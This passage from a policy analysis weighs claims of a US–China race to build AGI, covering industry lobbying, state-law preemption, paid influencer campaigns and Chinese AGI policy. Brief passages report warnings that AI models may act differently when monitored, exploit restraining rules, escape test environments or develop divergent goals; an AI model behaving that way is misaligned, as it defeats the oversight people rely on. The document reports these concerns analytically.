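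In its blueprint, OpenAI asked for faster permits, federal loans for new kinds of power plant, and loan guarantees to help AI companies buy American-made chips. It also wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for turbines and transformers, much as the USCC had wanted for its AGI project. Two months later Altman wrote that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. This did not strictly contradict the blueprint, because the guarantees in it were for chips. But Lehane's letter in March had backed government guarantees, loans and tax credits for AI infrastructure in general.

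### The fight over state laws

Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws within months of OpenAI's letter. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued, as Lehane had, that a patchwork of state laws would hold America back in its competition with China. On 1 July the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Some senators wanted to keep state laws that protected children and musicians, such as Tennessee's protections for singers, and they could do so without disputing Lehane's claims about DeepSeek.

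Congress rejected another attempt to preempt state AI laws later in 2025, and Trump issued an executive order instead (Arroyo, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*). The order, printed in the Federal Register, says that America is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It does not name the adversaries. Two of its three objections to state laws concern "ideological bias" in AI models and regulation beyond a state's borders, neither of which relates to a race.

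The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The order could not cancel those laws itself. Lehane had acknowledged in a footnote to his letter that pre-emption would need an act of Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which had sued Schmidt's commission, made a similar point against the order. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) quotes its director, Alan Butler, as writing that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

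Colorado did change its law. The order had singled out the state's 2024 AI act, which was meant to prevent algorithms from discriminating. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI sued over it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but Polis had voiced doubts about the act when he signed it, long before the order.

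In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed another approach, arguing that federal law already overrode state laws like Colorado's where the two conflicted. The strength of that argument does not depend on whether China has an AI industry.

In Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan circulated a draft in June that would have overridden some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Their bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. On 19 November Trahan proposed instead that federal rules be a minimum and that states could keep laws that protected people better.

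By then the industry's position was weakening. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported industry defeats in the Senate and in Connecticut. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) noted that Democrats had won the midterm elections and will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. After almost two years of argument, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules.

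### Paid messages about China

The industry also paid to reach voters. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir (Texas Tribune, 2026). Before the Texas primary in March 2026, one of the PAC's affiliates ran an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate. The advertisement praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" and did not mention AI.

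An offshoot, Build American AI, handles policy advertising. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported before the group's launch that it would promote federal instead of state regulation. It is a type of American nonprofit that can usually keep its donors' names private.

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in *WIRED* that Build American AI was behind a campaign to pay social media influencers. According to the newsletter article *The Influence Machine*, the marketing agency SM4 had offered lifestyle influencers on TikTok and Instagram $5,000 a video to talk about China and AI. The agency looked for women with left-leaning audiences and supplied sample scripts about China stealing American jobs, one of which ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*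 adds that the influencers were to bring up data privacy and national security. The money came from Leading the Future, which had raised more than $140 million in contributions and pledges. Viewers would not have learned who had paid for the videos. When Lorenz asked Build American AI for comment, a Republican operative replied for the group. In June the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online covered the story in *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026).

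The scripts contained nothing about whether China was building AGI or about state AI laws, the group's main concern. But viewers write to their representatives, and a member of Congress could mistake worries prompted by the scripts for independent confirmation of what an industry lobbyist had said.

Other influencers promoted chip sales to China. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X who had probably taken money to share articles about AI. The author, Philip Dowdell, found them because their links passed through a tracking address that the marketing firm Urban Legend appears to use. He counted at least two dozen AI campaigns. Some promoted Nvidia's chip sales to China, and many attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build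 American AI.

The evidence for payment is circumstantial but fairly strong, because Urban Legend's terms describe paying creators for tracked clicks and sign-ups. The links can identify the agency but not its client, so they do not show that Nvidia paid for anything. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies. Urban Legend declined to comment.

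Some investors have also used China to explain away opposition to data centres. The fund manager Gavin Baker said on a podcast that it was "starting to feel or seem like there might be a CCP-funded campaign" against the centres. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm* found that investors named people they suspected but could not link them directly to China. There is some Chinese influence in the debate, but residents who worry about electricity bills or noise have their own reasons to object. An official who accepts the theory has a reason to ignore their complaints without checking them.

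### What the claims changed

The companies' own documents prove that they made claims about China, and the December 2025 order is good evidence that officials repeated them. Neither proves that a claim changed a decision. The administration could also have influenced what the companies said, since a company that wants something from an administration has good reason to use its language. Trump's January 2025 order made AI dominance national policy, and Lehane quoted it back to him in March.

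The H20 chip is the best test of whether the race with China explains export policy, because the government changed its mind twice while China's abilities stayed much the same. It blocked sales of the chip in April 2025, a month after Anthropic had asked for controls on it, and lifted the ban in July. AP News' *Nvidia CEO downplays role in lifting US ban on chip sales* (2025) reported that Huang had met Trump shortly before the ban was lifted, though Huang played down his role. The administration was also negotiating with Beijing over trade. The administration then planned to allow the sales in exchange for a share of the revenue, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025). Trump later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 as well. Officials could cite the race to justify both the ban and its removal, so the race alone cannot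 explain either decision.

Anthropic and OpenAI both claimed some success with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Anthropic wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own submission, but still asked for strict export controls. In a letter that October, OpenAI (2025) welcomed the plan's recognition that America's lead depended on chips, data, talent and energy. But Trump had promised more energy and less regulation before either company wrote to him. OpenAI's less popular request on copyright got much less support. The December order called for a national framework in which "copyrights are respected", wording that OpenAI's opponents in court could also have endorsed.

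The companies' requests for secret information are more likely to have had an effect than those for cheap electricity, because fewer other people were making them. Lehane asked for "classified threat intelligence" for American AI companies. Anthropic wanted these companies to work with the intelligence agencies to monitor rivals' abilities, and wanted foreign AI to be a top priority for intelligence collection. By December 2026 the CIA was reportedly briefing both companies on China's progress, though it may have had its own reasons for doing so.

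### How far behind China is

The companies have a good case that the competition is close. OpenAI acknowledged how good R1 was, although it had a commercial reason to belittle a free competitor. By late 2026 the best Chinese models trailed the best public American ones by some months, and they were the strongest that anyone could download and run. The companies' financial interest is a reason to check their claims, but outsiders can check this one by testing the models, and the results support it.

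The gap between American and Chinese models is still hard to express as a single number, because a Chinese model may match American ones in mathematics but be a year behind in running long software projects. Tests of public models also don't cover what companies in either country have not released.

Delay matters more when the lead is small. If America is six months ahead, a law that delays its companies by three months would halve the lead. If it is two years ahead, the same law would reduce the lead by an eighth. This is the strongest form of Lehane's argument about state laws, but it depends on the length of the delay, for which he gave no figure. A law that requires a company to publish its safety plans would probably take days or weeks of work, mostly by people who do not train models, whereas a law that requires government approval before each release could delay the company by months.

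## What is known of China's effort to build AGI

Anyone can download a Chinese model and test how far it trails the best American ones, but such tests don't show what the Chinese government wants, who decides what the laboratories work on, or whether another laboratory is working in secret. Public evidence on these questions is much better than it was when Altman talked to intelligence officials in 2017, partly because Chinese officials and company heads now use the term AGI.

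### Three national plans

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. Its first two characters can mean "general" or "general-purpose", so the term can refer to a machine as capable as a person or to ordinary software with many uses. A translator can write "AGI" or "general AI" in English, and an American official who reads only the translation won't know there was a choice. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes a section on which translation to use.

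Matthew Johnson's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) quotes the Chinese wording of the 2017 and 2025 national policies. Zilan Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* gives the key terms of the 2026 plan.

| Document | Chinese wording | In English |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, July 2017 | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" |
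| AI Plus policy, August 2025 | 智能经济, 智能社会 | "intelligent economy", "intelligent society" |
| Five-year plan, March 2026 | 通用人工智能, 通用大模型 | AGI, which China is to "explore"; general-purpose large models, which it is to promote |

In the phrase from 2017, "general" might describe either the intelligence or the mathematical models. Johnson, of the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, takes the phrase as a sign that AGI was a research goal from the start. But he also writes that Chinese policy in 2017 and 2018 did not yet use the term 通用人工智能, although the phrase he quotes contains it. Qian thinks "general-purpose AI" was a safe reading at the time. On either reading, the government named a subject for theorists to study.

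China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the AI Plus policy to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson argues that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a national benchmark. The passages he quotes are about AI agents, models for scientific research and companies built around AI. China could achieve all of this with systems that fall well short of AGI, so the policy is weak evidence that China wants AGI.

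The five-year plan is stronger evidence. In it, the government promises to "explore pathways toward the development of" AGI and, separately, to promote general-purpose large models, for which it uses a different term. Qian points out that 通用人工智能 can therefore no longer safely be read as "general-purpose AI". Still, exploring pathways to AGI is a smaller commitment than building it by a certain date. The plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian cites another analyst, Poe Zhao, who found that the government's AI agenda for 2026 prioritized concrete deployment targets.

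Xi Jinping has chaired two study sessions on AI for the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership. In 2018 he urged scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" of AI, and in April 2025 he told the Politburo to seize the initiative. Johnson treats both speeches as support for AGI, though he concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018. The speeches are also consistent with wanting AI mainly to improve factories. But at the 2025 session the Politburo heard from Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI will come from machines that perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world.

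Local governments used the term earlier and more freely. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence to do basic research on agents with the core mental abilities of people. This is the clearest case of the Chinese state paying for AGI research under that name. In 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI", including through robots and brain-inspired methods. In 2025 Shanghai ran a programme that divided AGI into five subfields.

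Other local uses of the term are less convincing evidence of an effort to build AGI. In December 2023 Inner Mongolia and Anhui each hosted a competition for innovative applications of "general artificial intelligence". More than 120 companies entered Inner Mongolia's competition, and more than 300 teams entered Anhui's. Nobody had built AGI, so the organisers must have meant general-purpose models or used the term because it was fashionable.

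### Who pays and who decides

Most of the known money comes from companies. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, later published by Brookings, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan put Alibaba's planned investment in AI at over $53 billion in three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba's plan averages about $18 billion a year, about a ninth of the 2026 average for the four American companies.

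It is unclear how much the Chinese state spends on AGI, partly because it depends on what one counts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, describes provinces investing in local companies whose AI systems learn from workers on factory floors. Some Chinese scientists see such systems as the route to AGI, but a province may only want more productive factories. It is equally unclear whether the state funding for chips and shared computing that the USCC described should count as spending on AGI.

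Johnson's best argument about control is that the Chinese state can direct a laboratory without owning it. Under what the party calls the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds competitions and research, and sets standards for models. It expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn the results into products. A company that depends on the state for cheap computing and permission to operate will pay attention to what officials want.

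But AI scientists also influence the state. Qian found that the five-year plan's language closely follows what they had been saying for years. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argued in 2024 that AGI would come from combining general models with specialised ones, and the plan promotes both. She also found that state-backed laboratories were interpreting AI Plus creatively to justify the AGI research they already wanted to do. In the 1960s, CIA analysts mistook this kind of lobbying by Soviet scientists for Soviet policy. Some of the lobbying in China has succeeded, since AGI is now in the plan.

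In August 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua University, was still calling for stronger guidance from the national government, more support for research that goes beyond known methods, and one policy to coordinate ministries, laboratories and industry. Guangming Online's *坚定不移探索通用人工智能发展的中国道路* (2026) summarises the article in which he made these requests and called AGI the commanding height of future industry. Tang is one of the country's best-connected AI founders, so he would probably have known if the government were already running a crash programme, and he would then have had less reason to ask for a coordinating policy.

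On this evidence, the Chinese state encourages AGI research and pays for some of it, but companies and scientists make most of the technical choices.

### What the laboratories are aiming at

Several Chinese companies name AGI as their goal. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has described three bets on how to reach it: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk (2025), no major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted superintelligence before. In January 2026 Zhipu and Tsinghua University held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next, where speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Tencent discussed the future of AI and competition with the United States (ChinaTalk,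 *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026).

Talk about AGI is also good for business. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, described his vision of it in an interview shortly before the company went public. A Shanghai bar called the AGI Bar jokes that it is "all about bubbles". Qian remarks in *Inside China’s Giant AGI Wiki* that nobody would cite the bar as evidence of a race. Anyone asking whether "China" wants "AGI" should therefore define both words first.

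In Zhang's vision, his company would first build a "brain" that understands language, images and the physical world. It would then give it hands and feet, so that it could predict what an action will do, carry out the action and see what happened. The result would serve as a training signal to update the model, and the cycle would repeat. Researchers call AI that acts through a robot, a car or another machine "embodied". Many senior Chinese scientists believe that AI can't become generally intelligent without embodiment, because text and images contain only what people have already recorded.

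American laboratories are mostly betting on recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and runs the experiments that produce better AI. This is faster than experimenting with robots, because a software experiment may take minutes or days, while a robot has to move real objects and sometimes breaks. Nobody will reach AGI quickly if the Chinese scientists are right that embodiment is necessary, but if they are wrong, they have chosen a slower method than the American laboratories.

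Chinese laboratories are also using AI to develop AI. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The laboratory also trains its AI on records of how its agents use tools. Qian regards this work as an attempt at recursive self-improvement, although the researchers did not call it that and described it in terms of the state's targets for AI adoption. In February 2026 MiniMax, a company that its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. That figure alone doesn't show that MiniMax's research has sped up, since AI may be writing the easy code.

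By November 2026 some laboratory leaders were openly discussing recursive self-improvement. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu of Alibaba is a prominent exception.

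Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, writes kernels, the low-level programs that let AI run efficiently on chips. In a September 2026 blog post, translated in Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), he wrote that he expected AI to match him at this work within six months to a year. He kept working because other companies would build the same thing if he stopped, and wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He was writing about rival companies and his fear that Anthropic would control the most advanced AI, though an American official could easily quote the line as evidence of a Chinese government race.

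Chinese officials and state media mostly describe a more modest aim. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, calls AI a new engine of growth and says it should be a tool people can trust, but does not mention AGI. In *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), published in the party journal *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang Jianlei writes that people do not really want AI to be a separate "mind". He wants it to extend human abilities and thinks treating it as something more could lead to strategic misjudgement.

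In *我们需要什么样的通用人工智能*, published in the *Guangming Daily*, Fan Yaolin (2026) accepts AGI on the condition that society can govern it. Fan, who works at a research centre of the industry ministry, doubts that developers can build AGI first and add safeguards later, because models may behave differently when they detect monitoring and can learn to exploit the rules meant to restrain them. He does not speak for the ministry or the government, but his article shows that someone close to a ministry can argue in a national newspaper that AGI should wait until it is controllable.

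### The *Qiushi* article

On 16 November 2026, the party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article that came closer to American ideas about AGI. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article also warned that during a 智能爆发, or "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. In English, the term usually means a rapid rise in ability as AI improves itself.

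The article has raised hopes and fears about a change in Chinese policy. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, an expert on Chinese AI policy, said it contained the strongest language about a threat to human survival to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own officials, so the editors are unlikely to have printed such a warning by accident. Eleven days later, the journal's website repeated the passage in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The editors evidently stood by the warning, but their repeating it is not evidence that anyone higher up agrees.

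There are good reasons to read the warning cautiously. It takes up one sentence of a long article about global governance, most of which concerns deepfakes, attacks on infrastructure, the gap between rich and poor countries, and American-style export controls. The author quotes Xi several times but does not attribute this sentence to him. Some Chinese readers also take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve self-improving machines. The official press had already covered the subject in January, when the party's newspaper ran a conversation about superintelligence with the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi (People's Daily's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026)).

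Another possible explanation is that the editors wanted to prepare party readers for talks about dangerous AI. The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, where, according to Trump, the two agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Or the editors may simply have been following the news about American models escaping from test environments.

The article is ambiguous evidence that China is racing to build AGI. A government is unlikely to race unless some of its leaders think AGI is possible and important, and officials who read *Qiushi* are now more likely to think so. But the author concludes that countries should cooperate, and does not call for China to build AGI first or to slow down. The warning would matter much more if Xi, the Politburo or the State Council repeated it and attached an instruction.

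### Looking for a hidden programme

American intelligence agencies have published little about China's effort to build AGI. In their public threat assessment of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. That judgement is about AI in general, and the agencies could have based it on the plan China published in 2017. The Pentagon committee on adversaries' pursuit of AGI has not yet reported, and the CIA's briefings to AI companies are secret.

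Independent researchers have found no sign of a crash programme in public information. In September 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that there had been no signs of major investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. Qian agreed after the five-year plan appeared. She describes a movement that started with scientists and companies and is gradually gaining influence in Beijing.

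These findings are weaker evidence against a secret programme than a failed search by an intelligence agency would be. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Loke and Qian worked mainly from policy documents, speeches and research papers, where such a programme would not appear. The Soviet military built computers in the early 1950s while the Soviet press ridiculed them, and a Chinese military laboratory could similarly be working on AGI while public statements describe AI as a trusted tool.

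Still, a hidden programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would be awkward for China to run. It would need a large share of the best chips, which are scarce, and the companies that lost them would fall behind or complain. It would also need some of the country's best researchers, many of whom work for companies that publish papers, release their models for anyone to use or, like Zhipu, sell shares and have to report to investors. A small secret group is much harder to rule out.

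Officials may have trouble noticing a change. In *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the government develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. The paper appeared more than a year after the White House had told intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects, and its recommendation implies that CNAS found the existing tracking inadequate.

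### Chips, power and the distance to AGI

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best public American ones, but China has a larger problem with the chips it would need to go further. In *Hongqi Wengao*, Yang writes that China still depends on others for high-end training chips. He adds that foreign companies control the main software for building models, that China has too few basic researchers, and that most of the central ideas in modern AI came from the West. Tang Jie also acknowledges a gap with the international leaders.

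Admissions of weakness are usually more believable than boasts, but Yang and Tang have something to gain from theirs, because Yang wants China to become self-reliant and Tang wants support for research. A more optimistic official survey, produced by *Qiushi* and a state research institute in April 2026, placed China in the "first tier" of global AI development (Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026)). Both descriptions can be accurate, because a country can have excellent models and still lack the chips to train much larger ones.

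Yang thinks China's advantages are electricity, a complete industrial base, data and many places to use AI. He expects the shortage of chips to push Chinese engineers towards methods that need less computing power. DeepSeek's models are some evidence for this, although more efficient methods also help American companies, which have more chips to run them on.

How far China is from AGI therefore depends on which method will produce it. If the method is to automate AI research with AI, computing power matters enormously, because each automated researcher needs chips both to run and to do experiments. The United States would then have a large advantage. If AGI requires learning in the physical world, China's factories and robot makers would help it, and American spending on data centres would be less decisive. Qian suggests that each country's experts may prefer the theory that suits what their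 country already has. Chinese researchers who can't get enough chips, for example, have good reason to hope that AGI doesn't depend on them.

### Adoption, AGI or both

Analysts who look at the same evidence disagree about whether China is in a race to AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that it is not. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers see today's methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably an inadequate one. The leadership wants AI to raise productivity as the old model of cheap exports runs out, and its policies are meant to give companies computing power, data and reasons to use AI. In April 2025 China also passed a law that promised private companies stronger protection, which fits poorly with a state takeover of their research.

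Chan has made a similar argument with more attention to industry. He told Congress that Chinese companies are running several races at once: to make models more efficient, to get people to use them, and to put them into physical machines. The chip shortage gives the companies a reason to work on efficiency, and the government wants the other two. In his newsletter article *Does China care about AGI?*, Chan accepts that company heads and researchers talk openly about AGI, but finds that policymakers do not seem focused on a race to build it.

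Perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI is a general-purpose technology, much like electricity, according to American Affairs. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says Chinese engineers solve practical problems while Americans pursue philosophical questions about superhuman existence. AEI, an American think tank, found that some delegates to the annual meeting of China's parliament and its advisory body cheered for an AGI "moonshot" one year, but that most saw AGI as distant the next.

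CSET's researchers think China is pursuing AGI as well as applying AI. When Eric Schmidt and Jack Shanahan, a retired general, praised China for applying AI while Americans fixated on AGI, CSET replied that China had "by no means de-emphasized" its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. It says China is investing in several routes at once, including large language models, AI modelled on the brain, systems that connect computers to human brains, and embodied AI.

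CSET examined Chinese scientific papers published between 2018 and 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI, and the researchers concluded that China's claims to be working on AGI were genuine. The study is good evidence that many Chinese scientists were interested in AGI before ChatGPT made it popular, but weaker evidence of a state effort to build it. A similar search of American papers would also find plenty of work on these technologies, including at universities where the government did not direct it.

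In its report on Wuhan, CSET found scientists and officials trying out embodied AI on the scale of a city. Beijing researchers had proposed in 2021 that large models might reach AGI with help from agents that interact with natural environments, and Wuhan offered a place to test the idea. CSET treats the case as confirmation that China and the United States are in a race to build AGI, and it attributes the goal of building AGI to the Chinese government as well as to companies and institutes.

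Much of the dispute is about whether embodied AI counts as work towards AGI. Suppose a province pays for 500 robots that learn to pack boxes. Chan would call this adoption, since the boxes get packed and the province has fewer young workers than it used to. A CSET researcher might call it a step towards AGI, since the robots produce the kind of data that Chinese scientists think general intelligence requires. Both could be right. How the data is used would help show whether AGI is the goal. A manufacturer that only wants to pack boxes will keep the data for its next packing robot, while a laboratory that wants AGI will combine it with data from kitchens, hospitals and roads to train one model.

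CSET is right that a country can use AI widely and still pursue AGI, and the five-year plan has since strengthened its case. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke wrote that China's leaders had yet to make AGI a national priority or target. Six months later, the leadership had at least made it a subject for national exploration. But the weak point in CSET's argument is the word "race", because scientists in Wuhan and a government that pays them can pursue AGI for decades without trying to reach it first.

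Each side also favors a particular US policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke want the United States to cooperate with China on AI safety, which is easier to defend if China isn't racing. CSET wants the United States to try several approaches to AI and back them with national resources, and its case is stronger if China is already doing the same. These preferences don't make either argument wrong, and both sides quote public evidence that others can check.

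CNAS recommends that the United States keep its technology from helping Chinese AI, rehearse how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Despite these tough recommendations, it does not claim that China has started a crash programme. It examines China through four lenses and concludes that the country's approach is a "messy and still-developing mix" of all of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but unlike in Silicon Valley, it is not the guiding aim of the AI community in China, and might never become so. Qian similarly calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled".

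### What would change the verdict

Qian warns against waiting for Chinese officials to announce that they want AGI, because laboratories can build very capable systems under other names. The chips, money and staff that laboratories have are better evidence of such work than official statements.

| Statement | Verdict in late 2026 | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| China has an AI effort | True | Nothing likely |
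| The state directs it | Partly true. The state sets goals and funds some AGI research, but companies choose most of their own work | Orders that move chips or leading researchers from several companies into one project |
| It aims at AGI | True of several companies and some state-backed institutes. The government wants to explore AGI but mainly promotes adoption | A national AGI target with a date and a budget, or an instruction from Xi to reach AGI first |
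| It is secret | Unsupported. Most of the known work is public, and a small hidden programme is possible | A very large data centre with no customers, or researchers from rival companies who all stop publishing at once |
| It is close, or ahead | Close in released models, well behind in chips, and unclear in embodied AI | Mass production of Chinese chips that match Nvidia's best, or a Chinese laboratory whose AI clearly speeds up its own research more than American AI does |

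The case that China is racing to build AGI would be weaker if the ministries that carry out the five-year plan spent heavily on factory software and nothing on AGI. The plan's promise to explore AGI would then probably have been a concession to scientists like Tang. The case would also be weaker if Beijing let its AGI institute shrink, or if Chinese regulators started to delay powerful models until developers could show that they were controllable, as Fan would like.

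CNAS doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, even if China did start to race, because a state would still have to find valuable uses for it at a reasonable cost.

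## Race claims in Beijing, London and Brussels

Chinese scientists and officials have also told their leaders that the United States was moving ahead in AI. They had a stronger case than most, because American companies led the field. Speakers in London and Brussels usually warn of being left behind by both the United States and China.

### AlphaGo and the plan of 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go, a board game that comes from China. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, the investor Kai-Fu Lee called the match China's "Sputnik moment" and put its Chinese audience at more than 280 million. Two professors who had advised the government on AI made the same comparison to the *New York Times* in July 2017. All three had reason to like this story, since Kai-Fu Lee's fund invested in Chinese AI companies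 and the professors worked in a field that the 2017 plan would support. However, the professors had also seen some of the policymaking.

Elsa Kania, who studies the Chinese armed forces, found in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese strategists took AlphaGo's victory as a sign that machines might one day help commanders make decisions. These strategists were already studying American military AI projects closely.

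The American government also supplied material for race claims. In October 2016 President Obama's White House published a report on AI policy and a plan for federal research. The plan included charts showing that China had overtaken the United States in the number of papers on deep learning, the method behind most modern AI. Nine months later, China's national plan made the reverse argument, calling AI "a new focus of international competition" and saying that the major developed countries were bringing out strategies for it. This is good evidence that foreign plans were part of the case made to China's leaders, though the passage names no country.

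China's effort appears to have begun before both the match and the White House reports. The State Council listed AI among 11 priorities for its "Internet Plus" policy in July 2015, eight months before Lee Sedol lost to AlphaGo. Four Chinese agencies issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, five months before the White House reports. The science ministry was already drafting the national plan when AlphaGo beat China's best player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. The American examples probably moved AI up the list of priorities and helped its supporters ask for more.

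A Chinese adviser was right to cite AlphaGo as proof that Americans and their companies were ahead. The White House reports were much weaker evidence of a determined US government. It had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the Trump administration did little with the reports in its first year.

### How Beijing reads the American project

Americans have repeatedly announced a Manhattan Project for AI, and Chinese media have picked up the comparison. After Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, Chinese media widely called it the "AI版曼哈顿计划" (AI version of the Manhattan Project), a comparison that came from Trump's own order. But the mission was not a crash programme for AGI, and the comparison could have misled readers in Beijing who thought it was.

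In public, senior Chinese officials have mostly answered American talk of a race with appeals for cooperation. Premier Li Qiang warned in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed an international organisation to coordinate its development. That position suits China, which is short of advanced chips and wants the support of poorer countries. Chinese officials' internal discussions about the need to match the Americans are not public.

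Some Chinese analysts doubt that the American effort is as formidable as it sounds. The scholar Jiang Yuhao, writing in a Chinese policy journal after Trump renamed AI "super intelligence", argued that heavy American investment had done little for productivity outside the technology industry (summarised in ChinaTechNews, *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026). Jiang thinks that today's models handle routine office work but lack the unwritten knowledge of skilled factory workers, and that a few large companies steer American research and policy through their computing power, donations and defence contracts. He prefers China's AI Plus policy and openly available models. His article supports the Chinese government's approach, but it gives leaders little reason to fear that America is about to pull away, so it would be a poor argument for a Chinese crash programme.

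Chinese state media have also pointed to American lobbying to criticize Washington. In June 2026 People's Daily Online cited a *WIRED* report on influencers paid to talk about China and described their videos as a "grassroots extension" of an official campaign. The article linked the videos to the American intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, a House hearing that March on DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, and a US government evaluation of Chinese models. It accused the United States of "threat inflation" to justify export controls and lighter regulation.

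The paid campaign was real, but the article offers no evidence that officials coordinated with it. The similar wording could mean only that the scriptwriters had read official reports. The American industry was also divided over export controls. The article dismisses the threat assessment as "hysterical", although by its own summary a central finding was close to China's published goal for 2030. It is poor evidence of how American policy is made, but because it appeared in English, it is good evidence of what Beijing wants foreigners to believe.

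### Falling behind in London and Brussels

British advocates began by comparing Britain's computing capacity with other countries'. In March 2023 a government-commissioned review led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who also worked for Google, found that Britain had 1.3% of the capacity of the world's 500 leading supercomputers and had fallen from third place in 2005 to tenth. The same month the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised about £900 million for a new supercomputer and shared AI computing.

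In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including the promised machine in Edinburgh, saying that its predecessor had never set the money aside. Five months later the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain had to "win the global race" and took up an action plan by Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who had co-founded a firm that invests in start-ups. Clifford warned that Britain could fall behind the United States and China. He asked for 20 times as much public AI computing by 2030, and for "AI growth zones" where data centres would get planning permission faster.

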